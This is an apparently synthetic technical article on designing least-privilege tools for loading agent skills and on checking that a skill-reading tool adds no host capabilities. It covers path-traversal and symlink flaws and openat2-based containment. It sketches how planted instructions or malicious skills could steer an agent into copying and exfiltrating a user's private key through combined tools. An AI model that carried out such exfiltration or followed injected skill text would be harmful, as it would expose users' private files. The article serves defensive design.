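# Least-Privilege Tools for Reading a Skill Catalog, and How to Verify That a Tool Adds No New Host Capabilities

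## What a catalog-reading tool is, and what "no new host capabilities" claims

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop. Many agents also load skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular kinds of work, such as filling in a PDF form. The agent has a catalog of the skills it may load, and loading one means copying its text from disk into the model's context. The easiest way to do this is to give the model a tool that reads files. A catalog-reading tool is more limited, because it can only return the text of a skill from a fixed set.

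A developer who adds such a tool may say that it adds "no new host capabilities". This means that the model can now read the catalog, but what else it can observe or change on the machine stays the same. The claim is about what a program cannot do, so it is harder to check than a claim about what the program can do.

### From the model to the host and back

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the format of the arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, then other code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process in five steps: the application sends a prompt with the tool list, receives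 a tool call, executes code with the call's arguments, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more calls.

Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers. Calls to the rest are run by the host, the program that has access to the machine. The host's dispatcher maps the requested tool name to the function that runs. One sample dispatcher from OpenAI is a switch statement with cases for get_weather and send_email and an error for every other name.

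The model receives the tool's schema and the returned result, but not the host code that runs in between. The description "reads a skill" therefore doesn't limit what the host does when the call arrives. Finding the actual limits requires reading the host's code.

### What a skill is and how it loads

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads as needed. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Willison's *Agent Skills* (2025) noted that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters, and described the specification as tiny and "quite heavily under-specified".

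Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a directory that contains at least a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, in which the name may have up to 64 characters and the description up to 1,024, and the instructions follow. The directory may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. An agent loads all this in three stages:

1. At startup it loads the name and description of every skill, at roughly 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) each.
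2. When a task calls for a particular skill, it loads the full instructions, for which the recommended ceiling is 5,000 tokens. This is activation.
3. It loads supporting files one at a time, when the instructions refer to them.

The stages are meant to save tokens. Listing twenty skills takes about 2,000 tokens, while loading all twenty sets of instructions would take 100,000 if each were the recommended maximum length.

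The stages don't specify which tool loads a skill. In the PDF example Anthropic used to introduce the format, the model reads the skill's SKILL.md through a Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and then reads a second file, forms.md. The Bash tool can do far more than read instructions. The Agent Skills implementation guide also describes a dedicated tool that takes a skill's name and returns its text. When the model cannot read files, such a tool is the only way for it to load a skill itself.

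A skill's instructions do not execute. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and that the model chooses at run time which tools to call. Loading the instructions can therefore be only a read on the host, even though the text may steer the model into misusing tools it already has (a confused deputy problem).

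### The read_skill example

In an invented example, a desktop assistant runs as two processes on the laptop of a user named Ana. The agent process exchanges text with the language model, and a sandbox limits it to two connections, one to the model provider and one to the host process. The host process runs under Ana's user account.

An interprocess communication (IPC) channel links the two, and the host accepts one type of message on it, tool.call{name, arguments}. The name is a string of at most 64 characters, and the arguments are a JSON object (a set of labelled values) of at most 16 kilobytes. The host checks both limits, checks that the message came from the agent process, and passes the name to the dispatcher. The dispatcher has two entries. The tool list_events returns Ana's calendar for a given day, and send_email sends a plain-text message from her account to any address. Every other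 name produces an error.

The application's folder contains a catalog of three skills: meeting-notes, expense-report and travel-plan. Only expense-report has a supporting file, a table of reimbursement rates. Ana's home directory holds 40,000 files, including her tax returns and the private key she uses to log in to remote servers.

The developer proposes a third dispatcher entry, read_skill, which takes a skill's name as its only argument and returns the text of that skill's SKILL.md or an error. The names and descriptions of the three skills go into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start. The prompt therefore handles the first loading stage, and read_skill handles activation. Neither provides supporting files, so if the model needs the rates table, the developer has to move it into SKILL.md or add it to the catalog as another entry. The note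 on the change reads, "Adds read_skill. No new host capabilities."

Systems commonly use one type of message to call every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data, has one request for listing tools and another, tools/call, for invoking any of them. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a tools/call request carries the tool's name and an arguments object, so a server can add a tool without adding a new type of message.

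### Least privilege, and why the host makes it hard

The standard for judging read_skill is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university security course, reproduces the passage with its reasons. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit when a question of misuse comes up. In the example, read_skill's job requires three texts.

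The host process can open far more than that. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix function open(). The caller presents no credentials with the request, which succeeds or fails according to the file's permissions. When a function inside Ana's host calls open(), the operating system checks Ana's account but cannot check whether that function has a reason to read her tax returns. The function behind read_skill could open all 40,000 files, and only its own code limits it to three.

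In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file to show how a tool's arguments affect the access it needs. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", cp receives two file names as strings. Because the user could have named any file, cp needs permission to open every file the user can open. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes them to cat, which could do the job with no other access to the disk. A tool that takes a path needs the same broad access as cp, while one that only picks one of three texts needs as little as cat. The second tool still runs with all the account's access, however, as cat does on an ordinary Unix system.

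### Four kinds of host capability

A host capability, as the developer's note uses the term, is a way to observe or change the machine. The four kinds that matter are access to files, processes, environment variables and the network. Security writers also use "capability" for an unforgeable token that grants access to one object, which is nearly the opposite idea.

With access to files, the model could read Ana's private key and email it to a stranger through send_email. With access to processes, it could start a shell command that deletes her home directory, since the command would run under her account. Environment variables are settings that a process passes to the programs it starts. One of them, PATH, lists the folders where the system looks for programs. Pirch and colleagues describe how a skill that can modify PATH could replace a trusted tool with a compromised one, which the agent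 would keep calling by the same name. With network access, a tool that fetches web pages could send out Ana's appointments as part of a web address. The model can already send those appointments by email, but a copy of the email normally stays in her Sent folder.

None of this requires a malicious model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted because attackers can manipulate its output, for instance by planting instructions in text it reads. In all four open-source agents they studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. Those agents install third-party skills and work across a user's files, mail and accounts, so the result is weak evidence about how often a small assistant with three built-in skills would fail. The assumption that the model is untrusted still applies to such an assistant. A reviewer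 has to ask what the model could request, separately from how likely it is to request it.

### Reach

The claim "no new host capabilities" contains two claims, one about the model's reach and one about the host's wire surface.

Reach is everything the model can read or change through its tools, singly or combined. It can be put in the terms of the access matrix, the table that Miller and colleagues take from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, with a row for each subject, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Let T be the set of tools the model has, and let R(T) be the set of pairs (operation, object) available through them. This is roughly the model's row in the matrix. Let C be the set of catalog entries and t the new tool. The claim about reach is then:

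R(T ∪ {t}) \ R(T) ⊆ {read} × C

The formula allows t to add only reads of catalog entries to what the model can already do. In Ana's assistant, T contains list_events and send_email, and C contains three SKILL.md texts, so the right-hand side has three pairs and reach can grow by at most three reads. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a tool that always returned an error would also satisfy it. We need ordinary testing to find out whether read_skill is useful.

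The phrase "singly or combined" is needed because tools can reach more together than they can separately. Suppose the assistant also had a tool import_skill(path), which copies a file into the catalog and returns only the word "done". Alone, import_skill would let the model read nothing, and read_skill lets it read three texts. With both, the model could copy Ana's private key into the catalog and then read it as a skill. A reviewer who looked only at read_skill would miss this, so the formula has T on both sides.

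Miller and Shapiro make the same distinction between permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. They find it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant to minimize. Reach is a measure of authority. The model has no permission on any file in Ana's home directory, so its reach there depends on whether the host will fetch a file on its behalf.

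The distinction also determines what evidence a reviewer needs. Miller and Shapiro explain that one can derive a conservative bound from the arrangement of permissions alone, where the answer to whether a process can gain access is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The agent process is allowed to send messages to the host, and the host is allowed to open 40,000 files, so the answer for each of those files is "maybe". A reviewer can change that to "no" only by considering how the host's code behaves.

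A matrix also records access at only one moment, and Miller and colleagues object to security arguments that ignore how access may change. If an installer later puts a fourth skill into the folder, C has four members and the formula still holds, but the model can now read a skill that nobody reviewed. The claim is definite only if the developer specifies which entries C contains.

### Wire surface

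The wire surface of a process is the set of message types, fields and endpoints that it accepts from other processes. For the wire surface, "no new host capabilities" means that the host accepts the same messages after the change as before and validates them in the same way.

This matters because the sender may not be a model. If an attacker takes over the agent process through a bug in the code that handles the model's replies, they can write anything to the channel, including messages no model would produce. Each message type the host accepts adds host code that must withstand such input.

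In Ana's assistant, adding read_skill does not break the claim, even though the host now acts on a name that it used to reject. Before the change, a tool.call message with the name "read_skill" was well-formed, passed validation and reached the dispatcher, which returned an error. After the change, the same message takes the same route, but the dispatcher returns text. The message's effect has changed, and that counts toward reach. If the developer had written the permitted tool names into the validation step, adding a third name would change what the channel accepts, and the developer should mention that in the note on the change.

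### Either claim can hold without the other

Four versions of the proposal show how the claims come apart.

| Version of the change | Added to the model's reach | Change to the wire surface |
|---|---|---|
| read_skill(name), sent as tool.call | Three catalog reads | None |
| read_file(path), sent as tool.call | Reads of 40,000 home files and of anything else Ana's account can open | None |
| A new message, skill.read{name} | Three catalog reads | One more message type |
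| read_skill(name), sent as tool.call, with the size limit raised to 16 megabytes | Three catalog reads | Looser validation of every call |

The read_file version doesn't change the channel's definition, so a reviewer who watched only the IPC code would approve it. The skill.read version gives the model only the three texts, but it needs its own parsing and sender check. If the developer forgets that check, any other program that can connect to the channel can use the message too. The raised size limit is easy to overlook because it adds no new name, and it also affects list_events and send_email.

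### What a reviewer must establish

A demonstration cannot show that a tool adds no new host capabilities, because the claim covers every possible input. Calling read_skill with "expense-report" and getting the right text back confirms only that the tool works for that input. In the pages that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder attribute the difficulty of secure design to the "negative quality" of a requirement to prevent every unauthorized action. They observe that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try them. Testing every input is infeasible here, since there are more than 10^126 strings of exactly 64 printable ASCII characters alone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend line-by-line inspection and a design small enough to inspect.

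To check reach, the reviewer of Ana's assistant has to find the function that the dispatcher runs for read_skill and show that, for every possible argument, it returns one of three listed texts or an error. Neither the function nor anything it calls may open any other file, start a process, read or set an environment variable, or make a network connection. The reviewer also has to check whether list_events or send_email can alter the catalog or otherwise combine with the new tool.

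Some projects ask for part of this in writing. For example, the tool contract of Grida, a design application, gives each tool a "requires" entry that declares the runtime surface it depends on, including file reads. A reviewer still has to compare this declaration with the code.

The wire surface takes less work to check. The reviewer compares the host's message definitions, validation code and list of endpoints before and after the change, and should find no differences. The only host-side edits should be the new dispatcher entry and the function it calls.

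## The Agent Skills guide: looking a skill up by name instead of opening a file

A reviewer has much less to check if the function behind read_skill never opens a file. *How to add skills support to your agent*, the Agent Skills standard's guide for agent developers, describes two ways for a model to load a skill. In file-read activation, the model passes the path of a SKILL.md file to a general file reader. In dedicated tool activation, the model passes a skill's name to a tool built for loading skills, and the host finds the text.

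### When each method makes sense

File-read activation needs no new code on the host because the model opens the skill's file with a tool it already has. The catalog in the prompt gives each skill's name, description and location. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of the format, describes this kind of activation, with the model reading the file through a Bash tool. According to tRPC Group's *Skill*, the documentation for a Go agent framework, the agents OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw also open the file with a reading tool.

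For agents like these, the method adds no reach. If T already contains a reader that can open the skill folder, R(T) already contains those reads, so the difference in the formula is empty. Ana's assistant has no reader, so file-read activation would first require adding the read_file(path) tool, which would also give it access to her 40,000 home files.

A dedicated tool is optional when the model can read files, but the Agent Skills guide still calls it useful because it lets the host control what the model receives. The host can remove the metadata block from the top of the file, list the supporting files, ask the user for consent and record activations. It can also wrap the instructions in tags so that it recognizes them later and keeps them when it shortens a long conversation.

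The consent step works only if the model has no other way to read the skill. A model with both a file reader and a dedicated tool can avoid the consent dialog by opening the same SKILL.md with the reader. In the Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *skilltool* (2026), the generic read tool can always activate a skill. The package still includes an activate_skill tool because it offers only valid names, lists supporting files and avoids putting the same skill into the context twice.

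### A minimal read_skill

For Ana's assistant, the host needs roughly this code:

```
MAX_BYTES = 32768

start():
    catalog = empty map
    for each folder in APP_FOLDER/skills:
        file = folder/SKILL.md
        if file is missing or larger than MAX_BYTES: log, skip
        meta, body = split(contents of file)
        if meta.name != folder.name:                 log, skip
        if meta.description is empty:                log, skip
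        catalog[meta.name] = (meta.description, body)

    if catalog is empty: return
    tool_list.add("read_skill", name: one of keys(catalog))
    dispatcher["read_skill"] = read_skill

read_skill(arguments):
    if arguments has any field except name:  return error
    if arguments.name is not in catalog:     return error
    return catalog[arguments.name].body
```

The start function runs before the agent process has sent any message, so the model's output can't affect which files start opens. After that, the dispatcher calls only read_skill, which looks up a string in a map and returns text already in memory. A reviewer can see from three lines that read_skill uses none of the four host capabilities. All the file access is in start, where the reviewer has to check that APP_FOLDER is a constant and that the three folders contain what the developer shipped.

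The host looks up the name the model supplies in a map and never uses it as part of a path. If the host joined the name to the folder path and opened the result, a name such as "../../notes" could lead out of the folder, so the host would need a containment check. In JavaScript, the map should be a Map object, because a plain object also has inherited keys such as "constructor".

The guide only recommends a maximum length, so the enforced limit of 32 kilobytes is an addition. The recommended 5,000 tokens come to about 20 kilobytes, at about four characters of English per token, so the limit leaves some room. Since `start` enforces the limit, an oversized skill never appears in the catalog. If `read_skill` cut the text off instead, the model might follow an incomplete procedure as if it were complete.

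The pseudocode is also stricter than the guide about names. Agent Skills advises developers to warn about a skill whose name is too long or differs from its folder's name, but to load it anyway, since people write skills for many agents. The three skills in Ana's assistant ship with the application, so a mismatch is a packaging mistake that the developer should fix.

If the catalog is empty, the host adds no tool because, according to the guide, a tool with no valid options would confuse the model. The dispatcher therefore keeps its original two entries.

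The agent process needs the three skill names and descriptions for the prompt. The host can send them at startup, along with the definitions of list_events and send_email, without changing which messages it accepts. A new message for requesting the catalog, such as skill.list, would add to the messages the host accepts, just as skill.read would.

### Why the host checks the name again

The tool's schema lists the three names as an enum, meaning a fixed set of permitted values. Agent Skills recommends this so that the model doesn't invent skill names. In Google's *Activate skill tool (activate_skill)*, the tool's only argument is also an enum, called `name`.

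An enum makes mistakes less likely, but it cannot be the security check because an attacker who has taken over the agent process can ignore the schema. The membership test in read_skill therefore must not rely on the schema.

The enum and the host's check can also differ by design. In the package on pkg.go.dev, the developer supplies an initial list of names for the enum and a separate function that returns the currently available skills. The tool calls that function on every activation, so a skill added later will load even though its name is missing from the enum. This is convenient for a long-running program, but a reviewer who counts the names in the schema may get too low a number and should instead count the entries the host would accept.

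One skill tool written in Rust, with source code on docs.rs, returns an error that lists the available skills when it is given an unknown name. The list helps the model correct itself, and it reveals nothing new if the same names are already in the prompt. But a host may leave some skills out of the catalog, for example because the user has disabled them, and then the error must also omit them.

### Three valid inputs

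Since read_skill accepts only three names, a tester can try all of them and compare each result with the file on disk. Every other string fails the same membership test, so a reviewer has to consider only two cases: the name is a key of the map, or it is not.

A tool that reads files by path has at least 40,000 valid inputs in Ana's home directory alone, or more than 13,000 for each skill. The actual number is larger because one file has many paths. For example, /home/ana/taxes.pdf, /home/ana/./taxes.pdf and /home/ana/photos/../taxes.pdf all lead to the same file if the photos folder exists. Nobody can list all the valid inputs in advance, so the tool's safety depends on a rule that handles every spelling of every path correctly.

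### A startup snapshot or a fresh read

The pseudocode stores each skill's text at startup. Agent Skills also allows a host to store only the file's location and read the file at each activation. In the guide's performance comparison, stored text loads faster, while fresh reads use less memory overall and pick up edits. Storing the text of three skills of at most 32 kilobytes each takes under 100 kilobytes of memory.

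The choice also determines whether the catalog C contains three texts (a snapshot) or three file locations (fresh reads). With fresh reads, the tool returns whatever is at the location when the model calls it.

The difference matters if another tool can write to the catalog, as `import_skill` could in the earlier example. Suppose that after the assistant starts, the model uses `import_skill` to overwrite the `SKILL.md` of `expense-report` with Ana's private key. The next call to `read_skill("expense-report")` could return the key if the tool reads the file again, but with a snapshot it returns the original instructions. At the next restart, `start` skips the file, because a private key has no metadata block with a description. The snapshot doesn't make `import_skill` safe, though, because if the attacker could add a valid metadata block to the copied file, it would enter the catalog at that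 restart.

Some frameworks do offer such a tool. *Skills*, from the documentation for the Python agent framework AG2, describes a toolkit that lets the model search a public registry, install a skill from it and then load that skill. C then grows whenever the model installs a skill, so no list made before the session can be complete.

AG2's recommended plugin is much closer to the minimal tool. It fixes the set of skills when the developer constructs it, so the catalog in the prompt, the permitted names and the available tools always match. A newly installed skill appears only after the developer rebuilds the plugin or passes in a new one. A skill's text can still change, because a developer can define a skill in code with a function as its body, and AG2 runs that function on every load. The reviewer then has to read the function as part of the tool.

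Other products refresh skills more often. Pydantic's agent harness reads the skill files at the start of each run, and the harness from AWS fetches skills again when a new session starts. Solace's *Skills* describes a platform, Agent Mesh, that rescans its skills periodically but doesn't update a skill that a conversation has already loaded. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, watches the skill folders and picks up added, edited or removed skills within the current session.

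Live updates help people who write skills, who would otherwise have to restart the agent after every edit. Ana doesn't write skills, and her catalog changes only when the application does, so she loses nothing by using a snapshot. The developer could even compile the three texts into the program. The host would then read no skill files, and any change to a skill would require a new release.

### When two skills share a name

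A map holds one text per name, so a host that scans several folders needs a rule for duplicate names. The guide describes a "universal convention across existing implementations" that project-level skills (from the folder or repository the agent is working on) override user-level skills (from the home directory). Within one level, the host may keep either the first or the last skill it finds, as long as it is consistent and logs a warning.

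The convention is not universal. In Claude Code, an organization's skills override personal ones, and personal skills override project skills. In AG2, the last source in the developer's list wins. In the AWS harness, a skill supplied with an individual request replaces a default skill of the same name.

When two skills share a name, one can replace the other's text without changing the number of names. Suppose Ana's assistant also scanned project folders, and she opened a downloaded folder containing a skill called expense-report. Under the guide's convention, the enum would still list the same three names, but the text for expense-report would come from a stranger. Claude Code's order of precedence protects personal skills from this, but not the skills that ship with the product. Anthropic notes that a project's code-review skill replaces the bundled one. Solace reserves names that begin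 with "sam-" for its built-in skills and refuses custom skills that use the prefix.

A team may want to adapt a general skill to its own repository, which is a good reason to let project skills take precedence. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's three built-in skills. If the developer ever added project folders, it would be safer to reject any project skill with the same name as a built-in one.

When all skills are in a single folder, the format can prevent name collisions. The Agent Skills specification requires a skill's name to match its parent directory, and a folder cannot hold two subfolders with the same name. The guide's lenient loading removes this guarantee, because two differently named folders could both declare the name expense-report. The check on meta.name in the pseudocode restores it.

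### Skills from an untrusted folder

A newly downloaded repository may contain skills that the user has never read. The Agent Skills guide suggests loading project-level skills only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, so that the repository can't silently add instructions to the agent's context.

The host has to make this check before it builds the catalog. Descriptions enter the prompt at startup, so an untrusted repository with ten skills, each with a maximum-length description, could add about 10,000 characters of its own text to the prompt before anyone activates a skill. A consent dialog at activation would come too late to prevent this.

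Trusting a folder also means trusting files added to it later. If Ana marks a repository as trusted in March and downloads an update in April, any new skills in the update are trusted too. A snapshot would delay them until the next restart, and only checking their contents would catch them.

Ana's assistant scans only the application folder, so it doesn't need a trust check. But a later change could add a second folder to start without changing read_skill. The reviewer should treat that as a change to C and ask who can write to the new folder.

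### Supporting files and the advice to allowlist

The guide's dedicated tool may list a skill's supporting files, but the model needs a separate file reader to read them. Ana's model doesn't have one, so it cannot open the expense-report skill's rates table.

Several frameworks solve this with their own narrow tools. AG2 has read_skill_resource(name, resource), which it adds only if at least one skill has such files. Solace has separate tools to list, read and search the files, and hides those tools until the model has loaded a skill with files to read. tRPC Group offers a "knowledge_only" profile with three tools that load skills and list or select their documents, and none that run commands. Developers have to select this profile explicitly, because the default includes tools that execute commands.

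Ana's host could support the rates table with the same kind of lookup. At startup it would store the table in a map, keyed by the skill's name and the file's name together. The new tool would have one valid pair of arguments, and C would grow from three entries to four. If the tool instead opened the file's name as a relative path, it would need the containment check that read_skill avoids.

Agent Skills also advises developers to put the skill directories on an allowlist if the agent's permission system asks the user before the model opens a file. Otherwise, a permission dialog would interrupt the user every time the model tried to read a file bundled with a skill.

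Allowlisting the skill directory is reasonable for an agent that already has a file reader, if the directory is small and only the developer writes to it. Ana's application folder holds four skill files, none of them private. The allowlist would let the model read those four without asking, but it would still need her consent to read any other file.

A shared directory is riskier. The guide recommends scanning ~/.agents/skills/ so that skills installed by one agent are visible to others. An allowlist entry for that folder would cover everything those programs put there, such as a configuration file with a password for one skill's script. It would also cover skills the user has disabled, which the guide says to hide from the model. Listing each enabled skill's directory separately would grant less access. The entry should also be read-only, because a model that could write to the folder could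 change its own instructions for the next session. A symbolic link inside the folder can point to a file anywhere on the disk, so the host has to check where each path leads.

The advice doesn't fit Ana's assistant, which has neither a file reader nor a dialog. To follow it, the developer would have to add read_file first. Only the permission system would then prevent the model from reading Ana's 40,000 files.

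### Strands Agents: a plugin without file tools

The AgentSkills plugin in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents in Python and TypeScript, finds skills, puts their names and descriptions in the system prompt and provides one tool to activate them. It deliberately includes no tool for reading files or running scripts. The stated reason is that the plugin should not depend on where skills are stored or how an agent accesses their files, and the developer keeps control over what the agent can reach.

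The activation tool, `skills`, takes a plain string argument called `skill_name`, according to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_plugins.skills.agent_skills*. The type doesn't restrict the names, so a reviewer has to find the restriction in the tool's code. The plugin reads skills from folders when it initializes the agent. It can also fetch a `SKILL.md` from a web address when the developer constructs the plugin. The host makes that network request, but the developer, not the model, chooses the address.

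When the model activates a skill, it receives the instructions and a list of up to 20 supporting files. The catalog in the prompt also contains the full path of each SKILL.md. If the plugin's tool is the agent's only tool, the model can't use these paths, but a path may still reveal the user's account name. In Ana's assistant, the developer can leave the paths out because no tool there accepts one.

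The plugin on its own comes close to passing the check for reach. But the Strands Agents documentation then recommends file_read and shell as the easiest way to give a Python agent access to supporting files, and suggests a Bash tool and a file editor for TypeScript. A developer who copies either example gives the model a general file tool and a way to run commands, so the narrow activation tool no longer limits anything. A reviewer therefore has to check every tool passed to the agent, not just the plugin.

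A skill's metadata cannot substitute for that list. The format has an optional `allowed-tools` field, which the sample skill in the documentation sets to `file_read` and `shell`. Strands Agents includes these names in the text it returns to the model but doesn't enforce them. Listing or omitting `shell` in the field therefore doesn't change whether the model can use a shell, which depends on whether the developer supplied one.

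## Tools that accept a path: the MCP filesystem server flaws and Zed's skill reader

Suppose Ana's developer wants read_skill to return the reimbursement rates too, and adds a second argument, `file`, for a path inside the skill's folder. The host joins that path to the folder's path and opens the result. Since the host process can open all of Ana's files, only its check of the path stops the model from reading files outside the folder. If the check has a flaw, the tool is close to the read_file(path) version the developer wanted to avoid.

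### Two flaws in the MCP filesystem server

The filesystem server, one of the MCP project's reference servers, gives a model access to files in directories the user has allowed. In July 2025 the project published advisories for two flaws that let requests reach outside those directories. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate had reported both.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was in how the server compared the requested path with the allowed directory. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could give access to unintended files "in cases where the prefix matches an allowed directory". For example, if the allowed directory is /app/skills, the path /app/skills-old/notes.md starts with the same 11 characters. A text prefix check therefore accepts the path, although the file is outside the allowed directory.

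The second, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links that led out of an allowed directory. A symbolic link is a file that holds another path, which the operating system follows when a program opens the link. The server tried to determine where links led, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* attributes the flaw to the error handling in that step, which let an attacker bypass the whole check. A host that cannot resolve a path should refuse the request.

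GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) cites a different commit from the one that fixed the first flaw. Neither fix would have corrected both flaws, because a better path comparison doesn't detect symbolic links, and resolving those links doesn't stop the comparison from accepting skills-old.

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions up to 0.6.2 as affected, along with those from 2025.1.14 up to but not including 2025.7.1. Under the older numbering, the advisories give 0.6.3 as the first safe version, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.4. All the records list 2025.7.1 as safe, so upgrading to that version avoids the discrepancy.

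Both flaws have an official severity score of 7.3 out of 10 (High). Beber's announcement, which Intruder reproduces, scores the link flaw at 8.4 and describes it as a way to execute code. The filesystem server can write files as well as read them, and an attacker who can write anywhere can often get a program to run. In a tool that only reads, the same mistake would disclose files.

### Zed's read_skill in development

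Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and one of its development branches has a tool also named `read_skill`. In Zed's *skill_tool.rs*, the tool takes one argument, `path`, such as `~/.config/zed/skills/brainstorming/SKILL.md`. The host resolves the path and checks that it is in the global skills folder or the `.agents/skills` folder of an open project. It then looks up the resolved path again and returns a file's contents or a directory listing.

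The model can therefore read everything in those folders, including scripts and stray files. In the formula for reach, C would be two or more directory trees, and the tool would add a second operation, listing.

Sobo explains in *Fix read_skill tool failing on symlinked skills* that a separate tool was needed because the agent's read_file and list_directory tools worked only inside the project and couldn't open global skills. His change fixed the path check, which had resolved links in the requested path but not in the path of the skills folder. When the skills folder was itself a link, the two paths didn't match, and the tool refused legitimate requests. The new code resolves both paths before comparing them.

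With this repair, whoever controls the link decides what counts as the skills folder. That is fine for the global folder, because the user put the link there. But a project's .agents/skills folder may come from a stranger's repository. If it links to a directory outside the project, the comparison in this branch accepts files in that directory. The host should also check that a project's skills folder resolves to a path inside the project.

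When the folder's path can't be resolved, the code uses the unresolved path. This is less risky than the error handling in the MCP server because the requested path must still resolve and match. Returning an error would be easier to review, though.

### What the released version does

Zed's first stable release with skills was version 1.4.2, in May 2026, according to Zed's *Releases* (2026). Instead of `read_skill`, its agent has a tool called `skill`, which Zed's *Tools* describes as loading the instructions of an available skill. The documentation doesn't give the tool's argument, so a reviewer would have to read the code to find out whether the model supplies a name or a path.

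The released agent does use paths for supporting files. According to a built-in Zed skill reproduced on SkillsMP, the model receives the path of a skill's folder when it loads the skill. The model can then use read_file and list_directory there. These tools normally stay inside the project, but Zed's *Skills* notes an exception for the global folder, ~/.agents/skills. The safety of reading supporting files therefore depends on the general file reader.

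Zed asks the user before the model loads a skill that the user created or installed. Users can approve skills in advance with rules, which Zed matches against the full path of SKILL.md. The example pattern in Zed's *Tool Permissions*, `/code-review/SKILL\.md$`, checks only the end of the path, so it matches a code-review skill in any project as well as the user's own. A project skill also replaces a global one of the same name. Zed loads project skills only from projects the user has trusted, which reduces the risk, but a user who means to approve one particular skill should still match its whole path.

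The same page does not list `read_file` or `list_directory` among the tools these rules can control, so a rule that blocks `skill` may not stop the model from reading the same text.

Zed's file reader has also had a containment flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27967* records that before version 0.225.9, the agent's read_file and edit_file tools followed symbolic links out of the project. OSV's *CVE-2026-27967* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 (High). As *GHSA-786m-x2vc-5235* explains, the tools checked the path as written and never resolved its links. Zed already recorded which entries led outside the project, but the agent's tools didn't use that record. Restricted mode, which Zed uses for untrusted projects, didn't prevent the flaw. An attacker didn't need prior access to the user's machine, because a cloned repository can contain symbolic links.

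Some users need links, because Zed doesn't support custom skill folders and recommends a link for anyone who keeps skills elsewhere. Zed's *Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project* asks the user when a link leads outside the project, although refusing every link would be simpler. Judging by one of its tests, the user can approve such a link only one request at a time.

### Containment step by step

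A host that accepts a path has to do four things before it returns any text:

1. **Resolve the path.** The host rejects an empty or absolute path, joins the rest to the skill's folder, and works out the real location, with every ".." and every link followed. It resolves the folder's own path too. Any failure ends in an error.
2. **Compare whole components.** The host splits both paths at the separators. The folder's parts must be the first parts of the file's path, so "skills" no longer matches "skills-old". Rust's `starts_with` method for paths works this way, but JavaScript's `startsWith` compares text.
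3. **Apply a rule for links.** The host can refuse all links, follow those that stay inside the folder, or ask the user. Ana's developer ships no links, so her host can refuse them all.
4. **Open the file that passed the check.** The host must not look the path up a second time, because it may lead somewhere else by then.

On Windows, the first step is harder than it sounds. Neil (2025) points out in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that Go's test for absolute paths returns false for `\foo`, which is relative to the current drive. Some file names also refer to devices, such as `CONOUT$` for the console.

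The table shows which mistakes remain under progressively stricter checks.

| Check | ".." out of the folder | Folder with a similar name | Link to the outside | Link swapped in after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the joined path as text | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Remove "..", then compare components | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Resolve links too, then compare components | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
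| Open beneath a handle to the folder | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The last column describes a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The host resolves a path and approves it. Before the host opens the file, another program replaces part of the path with a link, and the host follows the link. Zed's development branch has a gap in which this could happen, because it checks the path and then loads the file by path.

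The gap is short, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Zed's developers describe fixing a similar race for this reason in their work on an operating-system sandbox for the agent's terminal, even though the gap there usually lasted a few hundred microseconds.

The race is useful only to someone who can change the folder but can't already read the files they want. A program with all of Ana's permissions gains nothing from it, because it can already read her tax returns, but a program with limited access could gain a lot, as could a model with a tool that writes files. Neil also mentions archive extractors, which an attacker may trick into creating a link and then following it. In Ana's assistant, neither list_events nor send_email can write to the skills folder, so the model can't exploit the race. If the developer added import_skill from the earlier example, they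 would have to reconsider, since a tool that copies files may preserve links.

### How openat2 and os.Root close the gap

The fourth step needs support from the operating system. A program can open a directory once and keep a handle to it, which still refers to that directory if someone renames it. The program then opens files relative to the handle.

On Unix systems the basic call for this is openat. According to the Go proposal that led to os.Root, openat by default permits absolute paths, relative paths that leave the directory, and symbolic links that lead out of it. Linux added a stricter call, openat2. With its RESOLVE_BENEATH flag, the kernel refuses the request if any step of the lookup would leave the directory. The kernel checks the path and opens the file in one call, so the host never approves a path that it has to look up again. With a second flag, RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, the kernel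 refuses all symbolic links, which would suit Ana's host.

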